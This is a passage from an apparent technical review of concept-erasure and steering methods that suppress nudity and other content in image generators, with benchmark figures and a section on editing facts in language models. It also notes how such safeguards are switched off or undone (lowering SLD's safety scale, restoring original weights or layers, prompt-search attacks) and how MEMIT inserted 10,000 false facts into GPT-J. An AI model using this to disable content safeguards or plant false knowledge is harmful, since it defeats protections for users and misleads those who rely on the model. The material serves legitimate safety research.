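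Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, intervene deeper in the model, in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the image separately. They first run the model on pairs of prompts, one with the unwanted concept and one without, and record the values that the layers compute. By comparing the two runs they build a mask, M, which is 1 where the values appear to represent the concept and 0 elsewhere. When a user later generates a picture, the method substitutes average values from the harmless runs in the masked places:

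new value = M × harmless average + (1 − M) × original value

On the full I2P set, NudeNet's count of exposed body parts fell from 665 to 6. FID improved slightly, from 17.00 to 16.65, while the CLIP score fell from 31.38 to 30.42, so pictures matched their prompts a little less well. Preparing the replacement values took about five minutes.

These results are sensitive to the choice of mask. When Sun and colleagues raised the threshold that controls the mask from 0.01 to 0.03, the share of prompts that still produced nudity fell from 1.9% to 0.42%, but image quality declined, with FID worsening to 55.09. Without any mask, nudity disappeared and FID worsened further to 84.57.

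### Models that finish in a few steps

SLD makes many small corrections over about 50 steps, but some newer generators need only one to eight. SLD's medium preset starts correcting only after ten warm-up steps, so it would never start in an eight-step run. *VSF* (2025) adds that developers usually design these fast models to run without classifier-free guidance, so an ordinary negative prompt has no effect. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, made negative prompts work in such models by steering away from them inside the attention layers instead.

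Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, tested steering on an eight-step version of FLUX. FLUX predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the image should move from noise towards a picture. Like Carvajal Reyes and colleagues, they estimate the finished picture and have an outside detector judge it, but they then correct the velocity:

correction = strength × t / (1 − t) × (gradient of g) / (1 − g)

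Here g is the detector's estimate of the probability that the picture is unsafe, and its gradient shows how to change the picture to alter that probability. The time t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished picture). The factor t / (1 − t) is 9 at t = 0.9 and only about 0.1 at t = 0.1, so most of the correction comes early. Choi and Yoon cap the factor near t = 1, where it would otherwise grow without bound.

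On 400 attack prompts, the unsteered model produced nudity 66.5% of the time. Two earlier steering methods barely changed this (67.5% and 63.2%), a third reduced it to 18.5%, and the new method reduced it to 5.2%. On a set of 79 attack prompts, the new method allowed nudity in 26.6% of images when it acted from the start and in 58.2% when it skipped the first step. A fast model therefore has little room for delaying steering to protect the composition. The method also needs a detector for each kind of content, because one trained on nudity does not detect violence.

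### Who controls the steering

An operator can change any of these methods without retraining. A service could use the weak preset for adult artists and the maximum one for children, or add an item to the list of unwanted content and see the effect in the next picture. Because the technique could also be used for censorship, Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who uses SLD to state which content it suppresses.

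SLD leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can still produce everything it could before. SLD depends on this, because a model that had learned nothing about nudity could not use the word to steer away from it. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate material from training data. They also acknowledge that someone could reverse the steering to make the model generate mostly inappropriate images.

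SLD is even easier to switch off. Setting the safety scale below 1 disables the steering, according to the documentation for Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a widely available version of SLD. Hugging Face no longer tests this version, but people can still use it. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues expect that a sufficiently skilled user could turn their method off too, and they propose fine-tuning the model so that its own weights produce the corrected predictions.

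## Erased Stable Diffusion: retraining the weights to avoid nudity

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) builds this kind of steering into the weights. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that a prompt for nudity moves the picture away from nudity. The edited model contains no steering code that a user could switch off, and unlike Safe Latent Diffusion, it runs as fast as the original. ESD needs only a short description of what to erase, such as "nudity", and no training images.

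### The training target

ESD starts with two identical copies of the model. One copy stays frozen and supplies the training targets, while the program changes the weights of the other. Each training step works as follows:

1. The edited copy starts generating a picture from the prompt "nudity", and the program stops it partway.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this half-finished picture twice, once with the prompt and once without.
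3. The program combines the two predictions into a target.
4. The edited copy makes its own prediction for the prompt "nudity", and the program adjusts its weights to bring that prediction closer to the target.

The target is the guidance rule with the sign reversed:

target = unprompted − η × (prompted − unprompted)

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. In the earlier example, the unprompted prediction was 0.2 and the prompted one 0.5. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. The prompt used to raise the prediction by 0.3, and now it lowers it by 0.3. When someone generates a picture with the edited copy, ordinary guidance exaggerates this difference:

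guided prediction = 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05

The original model gave 2.45. With η = 3, the target would be −0.7 and the guided prediction −6.55. These figures assume that the edited copy still predicts 0.2 without a prompt. The training doesn't guarantee this, because the target covers only the prediction for "nudity".

Gandikota and colleagues derive the target from a rule about probabilities:

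new probability of an image ∝ original probability / (probability that the image shows the concept)^η

Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce either of two images, and the probability of nudity is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With η = 1, the second image becomes nine times as likely as the first, and with η = 3, 729 times as likely. A noise prediction indicates, apart from a scaling factor, how to change a noisy image to make it more probable. Dividing by a probability therefore amounts to subtracting a prediction, which gives the training target above.

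The whole procedure takes 1,000 training steps with one image each.

### Which layers to retrain

ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the denoiser. ESD-u retrains all the other layers of the denoiser.

To see what the two groups of layers do, Gandikota and colleagues generated two similar pictures of a car, one from a prompt that contained the word "car" and one from a prompt that didn't. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word, while the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to each other, contributed in both cases.

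ESD-x therefore suits a concept that users ask for by name, such as an artist's style. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-x, other artists' styles hardly changed, while ESD-u also removed some features of those styles. For nudity they chose ESD-u, because many prompts that lead to nude pictures never mention nudity. ESD-u also removed more nudity in the comparison in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, where NudeNet detected 646 exposed body parts in images from the unedited model, 312 after ESD-x and 121 after ESD-u.

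But ESD-x can also suppress a concept when the prompt doesn't use the erased words. Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", and then asked for the tower by its usual name. The original model drew the tower in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average.

### Results on nudity

Gandikota and colleagues generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and counted the images in which NudeNet found exposed body parts.

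| Model | Images with exposed body parts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 796 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on filtered data | 417 | 48% |
| ESD-u, η = 1 | 134 | 83% |

They also reported that ESD-u reduced nudity more than Safe Latent Diffusion for every type of body part. Han and Li (2026) later got a similar result in *ForceForget* by counting body parts rather than images. They found 810 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 220 for Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum preset and 133 for ESD.

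Safe Latent Diffusion does better on the broader measure its own developers used, which combines NudeNet with Q16. The appendix to the ESD paper gives these results for the I2P categories:

| | Sexual | Violence | Shocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 35% | 43% | 52% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 14% | 23% | 30% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 6% | 14% | 13% |
| ESD-u for "nudity", η = 1 | 16% | 37% | 41% |
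| ESD-u for "nudity", η = 10 | 8% | 26% | 27% |
| ESD-u for Safe Latent Diffusion's full list, η = 1 | 17% | 24% | 16% |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of concepts. Safe Latent Diffusion steers away from 20 concepts, while most of the ESD models were trained to avoid only one. When Gandikota and colleagues erased the full list, the rate for shocking prompts fell from 41% to 16%, but the rate for sexual prompts didn't improve. ESD is therefore better at avoiding exposed body parts, while Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting is better at avoiding inappropriate images in general.

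Stronger erasure does more damage to the model's ability to draw other things. Gandikota and colleagues measured this by having the nudity-erased models draw ten kinds of everyday object and checking whether a classifier still recognised them.

| η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The strongest setting removes nine percentage points more nudity than the weakest but does almost five times as much damage to objects. The effect on general image quality is less clear. In the original paper, FID improved slightly with η = 1, from 14.50 to 13.68, perhaps because the reference photographs contain no nudity either. Han and Li found that it worsened, from 19.59 to 23.63.

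ESD works less well on whole classes of object. Gandikota and colleagues made ten more models, each with one class erased. The classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased class, but it also fell to 63.2% on the other nine. Churches were the hardest to erase (accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%) because the edited model tended to leave out the crosses but keep the building. Erasing French horns removed them almost completely but visibly distorted other objects.

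### Comparison with a model trained on filtered data

The edited model produced about a third as many nude images as Stable Diffusion 2.0, although the developers of version 2.0 had removed explicit images from its training data. According to Gandikota and colleagues, that training took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). On ordinary prompts, then, a short round of fine-tuning suppressed nudity better than one compute-intensive attempt at data filtering. The choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the result, since I2P should, if anything, be an easier test for version 2.0.

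The result is weak evidence about data filtering in general. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained separately, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the filter. The model also still produced 417 nude images, so it had not lost the ability to make them. A stricter filter might have led to fewer.

The test also can't distinguish a model that avoids nudity from one that never learned to draw it, because both would get a low count. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) tested ESD and Stable Diffusion 2 with an attack that searches for prompts to bring nudity back. It succeeded 76.1% of the time against ESD and 73.8% against Stable Diffusion 2, so ESD's large advantage on ordinary prompts disappeared under this attack.

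### The claim of permanence

Gandikota and colleagues concluded that ESD removes concepts "permanently" and that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Elsewhere they write only that users cannot *easily* circumvent it. A user can't undo ESD by deleting a line of code, as they can with the safety checker. But the experiments don't show that the removal is permanent, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the edited model again or use an automated search for prompts that restore the concept. Much of the later research on concept erasure has examined the claim of permanence.

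Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, developed a similar method at the same time and made more modest claims about it. They acknowledged that anyone with full access to the weights could reintroduce an erased concept, and that someone without that access might still find a prompt that brings it back.

### Concept ablation: choosing a replacement

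ESD moves the picture away from a concept but doesn't specify what to draw instead. In concept ablation, the method of Kumari and colleagues, the developer chooses a replacement, called the anchor. To remove the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, for example, they used "cat" as the anchor and trained the model to make the same noise prediction for "photo of a Grumpy Cat" as for "photo of a cat":

error = | prediction for the anchor prompt − prediction for the target prompt |

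In the running example, if the anchor prompt gives 0.3, the model learns to predict 0.3 for the unwanted prompt too. The guided prediction is then 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95, compared with −2.05 under ESD. The change is smaller than under ESD, and the model draws what it would have drawn for the anchor prompt.

The model generates its own training set of about 1,000 pictures from anchor prompts. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", the procedure also includes ordinary training on the anchor so that the model can still draw other cats. It takes about five minutes per concept.

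Kumari and colleagues' method worked particularly well on memorised images, training pictures that a model reproduces almost exactly. For eight prompts known to trigger them, the share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3% on average. But a prompt that used another name for a removed concept could still produce it. After the researchers removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting, and they had to remove that title separately.

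Kumari and colleagues did not test concept ablation on nudity, and later tests conflict. Han and Li found that it reduced the number of detected body parts from 810 to 176. In *SafeDiffusion-R1* the number rose from 646 to 838, and Chavhan and colleagues also got very poor results. The outcome may depend on the training settings and on the anchor, the concept that replaces the erased one, since nudity has no obvious replacement as Grumpy Cat does.

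### ConceptPrune: setting weights to zero

ConceptPrune comes close to cutting out "the nudity part" of a model. It does no training at all. Chavhan and colleagues run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted concept, such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat". They then score the weights in the second half of each feed-forward layer:

score = size of the weight × strength of the signal it receives

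If a weight of −0.5 receives a signal of strength 4 with the unwanted concept and 1 without it, its scores are 2 and 0.5. The method sets a weight to zero if it is among the highest-scoring weights in its row when the concept is present and it scores higher with the concept than without. Chavhan and colleagues found that, for most concepts, it was enough to examine about the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, in which the model determines the objects and the style.

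The selected weights make up about 0.12% of the model, or roughly a million. On I2P, the number of prompts that led to nudity fell from 796 to 47, a reduction of 94.1%, compared with 88% for ESD in the same test. (The figure of 796 matches the one Gandikota and colleagues reported for Stable Diffusion 1.4, although Chavhan and colleagues edited version 1.5, so the percentage may be slightly off.)

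Such a small fraction suggests that the model's knowledge of a concept is more concentrated than the problem of mixed neurons would imply. But the selected weights also affect other concepts. Erasing the English springer, a dog breed, also removed some related breeds, and Chavhan and colleagues expect that erasing a very large number of objects would lower image quality overall. They too call their method permanent, but anyone with the original weights can restore the removed ones.

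### Reinforcement learning: scoring the finished pictures

ESD and concept ablation train the model on a target for each noise prediction. Several methods from 2026 score whole pictures instead. The model generates pictures, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the denoising steps that produced high-reward pictures more likely. The developer has to design a reward that the model can't earn by producing harmless nonsense, but doesn't have to specify the correct prediction at each step.

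SafeDiffusion-R1 uses a relative of CLIP to calculate the reward. Its developers, Kumar and colleagues, average the vectors of some safe descriptions, subtract the average for some unsafe ones, and scale the result to length 1. The result is a "safety direction". If a prompt is unsafe, they shift its vector in this direction before comparing it with the picture:

reward = similarity between the picture and (prompt + 0.5 × safety direction)

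A picture of a clothed person in the requested setting can then earn a higher reward than the nude the prompt asked for. For safe prompts the reward is simply the similarity between picture and prompt. The program generates a group of pictures for each prompt and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four pictures get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The training makes pictures like the 0.6 one more likely and pictures like the 0.2 one less likely. Unsafe prompts tend to have widely varying rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation stops such prompts from dominating the training.

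The main version reduced the number of detected body parts from 646 to 31. A variant trained to avoid unsafe content, without any safe descriptions to move towards, reduced it to 15. The main version did better on other kinds of harm. Q16 flagged 48.9% of the unedited model's I2P images, 18.1% of the main version's and 33.4% of the variant's. The paper's summary combines the 15 body parts with the 18.1%, although no single model achieved both. The main version became better at following prompts with several objects, partly because its training included such prompts, but its FID worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, compared with 40.73 for ESD.

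Han and Li train the model on the sum of two rewards. One comes from a classifier for pornographic images. For the other, a captioning program describes the picture, a filter deletes sexual words from the description, and CLIP measures how well the picture fits what remains. "A nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair", so this reward favors images that keep the woman and her hair. Training took about 12 GPU-hours and reduced the number of detected body parts from 810 to 38.

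Han and Li also found a weakness in ESD that tests with text prompts alone can't reveal. Stable Diffusion can start from an existing picture instead of pure noise. When they supplied a nude picture and asked for "a photo of a naked person", only 12.4% of the ESD model's images were free of nudity, compared with 96.4% for their own model. When the starting picture contained no nudity, 87.2% of the ESD model's images were free of it.

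*FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast generator that predicts velocities instead of noise. ESD doesn't transfer easily to such models, and *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which works similarly. FlowErase-RL switches between a reward for avoiding the concept and a reward for drawing unrelated prompts as before. It trains more on unrelated prompts when erasure is going well and less when erasure slips.

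The three papers all count detected body parts on I2P:

| Source and model | Unedited | ESD | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 121 (−81%) | 31 (−95%) |
| Han and Li, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 810 | 133 (−84%) | 38 (−95%) |
| *FlowErase-RL*, FLUX.1 Schnell | 602 | 419 (−30%) | 53 (−91%) |
| *FlowErase-RL*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 743 | – | 29 (−96%) |

The starting counts differ, so only the percentages are comparable across rows. ESD's reduction on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is close to the 83% that Gandikota and colleagues found by counting images, and the newer methods remove most of the nudity that ESD misses.

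The side effects of FlowErase-RL depended on the model. On FLUX.1 Schnell, FID improved slightly, from 21.98 to 21.27. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it worsened from 34.86 to 56.38, and pictures matched their prompts less well. The paper suggests that a smaller model is easier to change and therefore easier to damage.

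## Unified Concept Editing: changing weights by formula

ESD and the methods that followed it change a model's weights through many small training steps. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) uses a formula to compute the new weights in one step, which takes less than a minute. The developer lists the concepts to change, what each should become, and the concepts that should stay the same. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), some of whom had also worked on ESD, introduced the method in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. UCE, which is the closest thing to editing a model by hand, grew out of work on correcting facts in language models.

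### Editing facts in language models

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a language model stores a fact such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle". They ran GPT-2 XL on the sentence and recorded its internal values. Then they added noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually made the model fail to give the right answer, and put the recorded values back one at a time to see which restored it. Across 1,000 facts, restoring the middle-layer values at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect on the answer, mostly through the feed-forward layers.

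Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight table in such a layer as a memory. A vector k, the key, represents the subject, and the table turns it into a vector v = Wk, the value, which represents what the model knows about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the table so that the subject's key, k\*, produces v\*:

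new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C summarises the keys that the layer receives when the model processes Wikipedia text, and Λ is a column of numbers scaled so that the new table gives exactly v\* for k\*. Of all the changes that achieve this, the formula gives the one that least alters the table's outputs for other keys. The added part is one column times one row, the smallest possible LoRA-style addition. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use this structure to identify the edited layer.

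ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which solves for many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. In one test, MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The edited model gave the new fact a higher probability than the true one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before the edits. Each edit works in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

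### TIME: the same idea for images

Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, carried the idea over to image generators. Their method, TIME, takes two prompts, such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". Because the text encoder mixes information between words, the vector for "roses" in the second prompt already carries some of the meaning of "blue". TIME changes the two cross-attention tables that act on the text, so that plain "roses" produces nearly the same keys and values as the "roses" in "blue roses". For each table it minimises

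error = Σ |Wc − v\*|² + λ × |W − W_old|²

Here c is the vector for a word in the plain prompt, and v\* is the old table's output for the same word in the blue prompt. The second term penalises any change to the table, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

A TIME edit changes 2.2% of the weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser and takes about 0.4 seconds. Over 104 test edits, 88.1% of images for the edited prompt showed the new attribute, as did 69.0% of images for related prompts. The edits also had large side effects on neighbouring prompts whose images should not have changed, where the share of images with the usual attribute fell from 90.1% to 68.3%. For example, an edit that turns dogs green can turn some cats green too. TIME's penalty can't prevent this well because it treats all changes to the table alike, without accounting for which concepts the developer wants to keep.

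### The UCE formula

UCE adds a list of concepts to preserve. If c is the vector of a concept to edit, v\* its new output and p the vector of a concept to preserve, the error is

error = Σ |Wc − v\*|² + Σ |Wp − W_old p|²

The first sum runs over the edited concepts and the second over the preserved ones. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero (after dividing by 2):

Σ (Wc − v\*)cᵀ + Σ (Wp − W_old p)pᵀ = 0

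Moving everything that doesn't contain W to the right gives

W (Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ) = Σ v\*cᵀ + Σ W_old ppᵀ

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the new table:

W = (Σ v\*cᵀ + Σ W_old ppᵀ) (Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ)⁻¹

A product such as ccᵀ is a square table that contains the product of each pair of numbers in c. The inverse exists only if the listed vectors cover every dimension of the text vectors, so UCE also preserves one extra vector along each axis. The formula reduces to TIME if a developer preserves only these extra vectors, suitably scaled, and to MEMIT if the preserved list covers nearly everything the model learned in training.

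The developer chooses the kind of edit by choosing v\*:

- To erase an artist's style, v\* is the old output for a broader concept, such as "art".
- To moderate nudity, v\* is the old output for an empty prompt.
- To debias a profession, v\* is the profession's own output plus adjustable amounts of attributes such as "male" and "female".

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that text vectors have only two numbers and that the old table, [[1,0],[0,1]], leaves every vector unchanged. The developer wants to send the concept (1,0) to (0,1) and to preserve (0,1). Leaving out the extra vectors along the axes, the parts of the formula are:

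- v\*cᵀ = [[0,0],[1,0]]
- W_old ppᵀ = [[0,0],[0,1]]
- ccᵀ + ppᵀ = [[1,0],[0,1]], which is its own inverse

The new table is therefore W = [[0,0],[1,1]]. It sends (1,0) to (0,1) and leaves (0,1) unchanged, so it meets both requirements exactly. But it also moves a third concept at (0.8,0.6), which the developer didn't list, to (0,1.4), which differs from (0,1) only in length.

Adding the third concept to the preserved list helps only partly. The formula then gives W = [[0.32,0.24],[0.68,0.76]], which misses all three targets:

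| Concept | Wanted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0), edited | (0,1) | (0.32,0.68) |
| (0,1), preserved | (0,1) | (0.24,0.76) |
| (0.8,0.6), preserved | (0.8,0.6) | (0.4,1.0) |

The formula can't meet all three requirements exactly in two dimensions, so it minimizes the total error. Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, which allows many more requirements to be met at once. But related concepts have similar vectors, so their requirements still conflict.

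### Erasing, moderating and debiasing

UCE erased objects well when its developers, Gandikota and colleagues, repeated the ESD paper's test on ten classes of object in Stable Diffusion. A classifier's average accuracy on the erased class fell to 2.6%, compared with 12.6% for ESD. Its accuracy on the other nine classes, which ESD had damaged, stayed at about 80%. Accuracy on churches, which ESD had mostly failed to remove, fell to 8.4%.

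UCE reduced detected nudity on I2P by 49%, compared with 64% for the stronger version of ESD in the same comparison. Its effect on nudity is limited because, like ESD-x, it changes only the cross-attention tables. But UCE did less damage than ESD. Its CLIP score on ordinary captions was 31.26, almost the same as the original model's 31.32, while ESD's was 30.45.

For debiasing, applying the formula once isn't enough, because the right amount of each attribute differs between professions. The program generates test pictures, uses CLIP to estimate the share of men and women, adjusts the amounts and applies the formula again. When a profession comes within five percentage points of the target, the program moves it to the preserved list. Over 35 professions, the average deviation from an even split fell from 0.67 (a ratio of about five to one) to 0.22 (about three to two), on a scale where 0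 is even and 1 means that everyone has the same gender. TIME reduced it to 0.44. Some professions that started nearly balanced got worse, such as counsellor, which went from 0.06 to 0.40. Bias can also return through other words in the prompt. For example, the share of men was 50% for "person" and 88% for "successful person".

Developers can also combine the three kinds of edit. One model with artists erased, professions debiased and nudity moderated had a gender deviation of 0.27 and produced 58% less nudity, so the edits did not seriously interfere with each other.

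### Preserving concepts exactly

UCE did worse in a later test. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, CVPR 2026) repeated the object test with stricter rules, such as counting a "tape player" as a cassette player. After UCE had erased golf balls, the classifier still recognised them in 56% of images, compared with 0.8% in the original test. Erasing cassette players lowered accuracy on the other nine classes by 20.8 percentage points.

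Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to the compromise in the last example. UCE minimises a total error, so a preserved concept can move if this lets an edited one get closer to its target. They prove that the more a preserved vector overlaps with the edited one, in a suitable measure, the further it must move. Their own method makes preservation a strict condition instead:

(W − W_old) p = 0 for every preserved concept p

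It uses two projections, each of which keeps only the part of a vector that lies in certain directions. The first builds a replacement for the unwanted concept from the part it shares with a set of safe concepts, which keeps the edit small. The second limits weight changes to directions that no preserved concept uses. Both have exact formulas, and the whole edit takes about seven seconds, the same as UCE on the same hardware.

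| Average over ten objects | Erased object still recognised | Drop in accuracy on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, double projections | 0.8% | 2.4 points |
| FLUX, UCE | 23.9% | 2.2 points |
| FLUX, double projections | 1.0% | 0.6 points |

The strict condition can leave no room for edits. In the two-dimensional example, two preserved concepts use every direction, so the method couldn't change anything. For long lists, Zhang and colleagues therefore preserve only the main directions and accept small errors in the rest. Even with a short list, preservation isn't perfect in Stable Diffusion. The text encoder adds information about each word's position and mixes the words together, so the vectors that reach the edited tables differ slightly from those on the list. On FLUX, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by editing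 the first layer of the text encoders instead, though users could presumably undo that edit by restoring the original encoders.

The main tests covered objects and artists' styles. Nudity is probably harder to remove, since it doesn't depend on a few words that a developer can list.

### How many edits a model can take

A company that receives removal requests will want to make hundreds of edits, and both language models and image models eventually break down under that many. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used ROME to edit GPT-J one fact at a time. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, changed its answers about similar subjects and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose almost all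 the earlier edits and fail at the ordinary tasks. These disabling edits shifted the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

Meng and colleagues had found that ROME already got worse at 32 edits. They scored all the inserted facts together, whereas Gupta and colleagues checked whether the newest edit worked, which probably explains much of the difference. MEMIT's 10,000 facts went in as one batch. When Gupta and colleagues instead made MEMIT edits in sequence, the model went through the same two phases of slow and then sudden loss. GPT-J and these editing methods are now old, and later methods for language models limit the drift or keep the edits in a separate memory.

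UCE can erase about 100 artists at once before Stable Diffusion suffers badly:

| Artists erased | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

As the erased list grew, the preserved list shrank from 950 artists in the second row to none in the last, so the table doesn't separate the effect of erasing more artists from the effect of preserving fewer.

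Requests that arrive one after another are much harder to handle. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time and checked whether a vision model could still recognise 100 others. They compared older methods with SPEED, a formula-based method from 2026 that protects preserved concepts by projection, and with CEASE, their own extension of SPEED.

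| After 100 erasures | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.52 |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 21.96 |
| UCE | 0% | 0% | 13.15 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.14 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.24 |

UCE's perfect erasure score is uninformative here, because the model could no longer draw anyone. UCE also ruined the model when it erased 100 artists' styles in sequence, leaving a CLIP score of 13.97, but not when it erased 100 in a single batch. The two experiments used different lists of concepts to preserve, but the gap is so large that erasing in sequence is probably part of the cause.

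Wu and colleagues explain how the damage builds up. Each edit is again one column times one row. The row determines how strongly a prompt triggers the edit, and the column determines which direction the edit pushes the output. If 100 edits each push the output for an unrelated prompt by 0.01 in the same direction, the total is 1. If the pushes are all at right angles to each other, the total is only 0.1. Using the same replacement for many edits adds to the damage. When every celebrity is turned into "person", each edit may also change the output for "person", which the earlier edits depend on.

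CEASE therefore prevents any edit from changing the output for "person", and when it detects interference, it removes the part of a new edit that points in the main directions of earlier ones. Protecting "person" alone lowered the FID, measured here against the unedited model's pictures, from 107.2 to 48.6, and adding the second step lowered it to 46.2. Interference doesn't fully explain the difference in picture quality, though. By the paper's own measure of interference, UCE disturbed unrelated prompts slightly less than CEASE did, yet its pictures were far worse. Wu and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion models, with at most 100 edits.

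### BLOCK: replacing a layer in newer models

In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the text encoder computes the vectors for a prompt once and passes the same ones to every cross-attention layer. UCE relies on this, because it lets a developer list the vector for "nudity" in advance. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, each layer updates the text vectors together with the image. In deeper layers, the vector for "nudity" therefore depends on the rest of the prompt and on the half-finished picture, so no fixed list can cover it. A developer can still apply the formula, but it fits these models less well.

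BLOCK, which Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, published in June 2026, acts before this mixing starts. In these models the text vectors pass through a narrow layer on their way from the text encoder to the image generator. The same is true of Infinity, which builds an image from coarse to fine by predicting it bit by bit. BLOCK replaces this layer with a transcoder, a small network that imitates the layer but first splits each vector into a few separate features:

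1. The transcoder expands the vector to 16 times its length and keeps only the 32 largest values.
2. It multiplies each of these values by a column of weights and adds up the results, which gives nearly the same output as the original layer.
3. To remove "Van Gogh", the developer looks up which features the words activate.
4. The developer then overwrites the columns for those features, so that "Van Gogh" produces the output of an empty prompt.

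For example, suppose a feature has the value 2 for "Van Gogh", and the matching feature for the empty prompt has the value 1. BLOCK replaces the first feature's column with half of the second's, so the "Van Gogh" feature now contributes the same amount as the empty prompt's feature (2 × ½ = 1). The edit also affects any other word that activates the same feature, so the method needs features with a single clear meaning.

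BLOCK is only partly an edit by formula, because the developer has to train the transcoder first. Training takes from about 11 minutes for the smaller Infinity model to about 100 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5. After that, each removal takes about a second or less. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX also need a second transcoder, because a summary of the whole prompt enters the generator by a separate route. BLOCK's removals don't build on each other as UCE's do, so their order makes no difference. Performance declined only gradually over ten removals.

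Kumar and colleagues tested BLOCK mainly on ten styles and 20 kinds of object. On FLUX, 88.6% of images no longer showed the removed style, compared with 67.4% for UCE. Both figures overstate the effect of editing, because unedited FLUX showed the requested style in only 31.8% of images, so a model with no edit would score about 68%. By this measure UCE did nothing to remove styles, while BLOCK cut the share of images with the style from about 32% to 11%. The results for objects are more convincing, because unedited FLUX drew them correctly 95.3% of the time and BLOCK reduced this to 6.8%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE removed objects more often than BLOCK (84.5% against 68.0%) but did more harm to images of other objects.

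In a smaller test on nudity using I2P prompts, BLOCK reduced the number of detections for FLUX from 605 to 153, and UCE reduced it to 173. BLOCK's advantage was mostly in image quality. Its FID was 22.8, compared with 30.7 for UCE and 21.3 for the unedited model.

Kumar and colleagues call the change non-removable, even for someone who has the weights. They argue that a user can't simply delete the transcoder, as they could an add-on filter, because it replaces a layer the model needs. But the original layer is already public for Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity, so a user can put it back. With a new model, an attacker would have to retrain the layer. The paper's robustness tests search for prompts that bring a concept back, so they don't measure how much retraining an attacker would need.

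## Tests of whether an erased concept is gone

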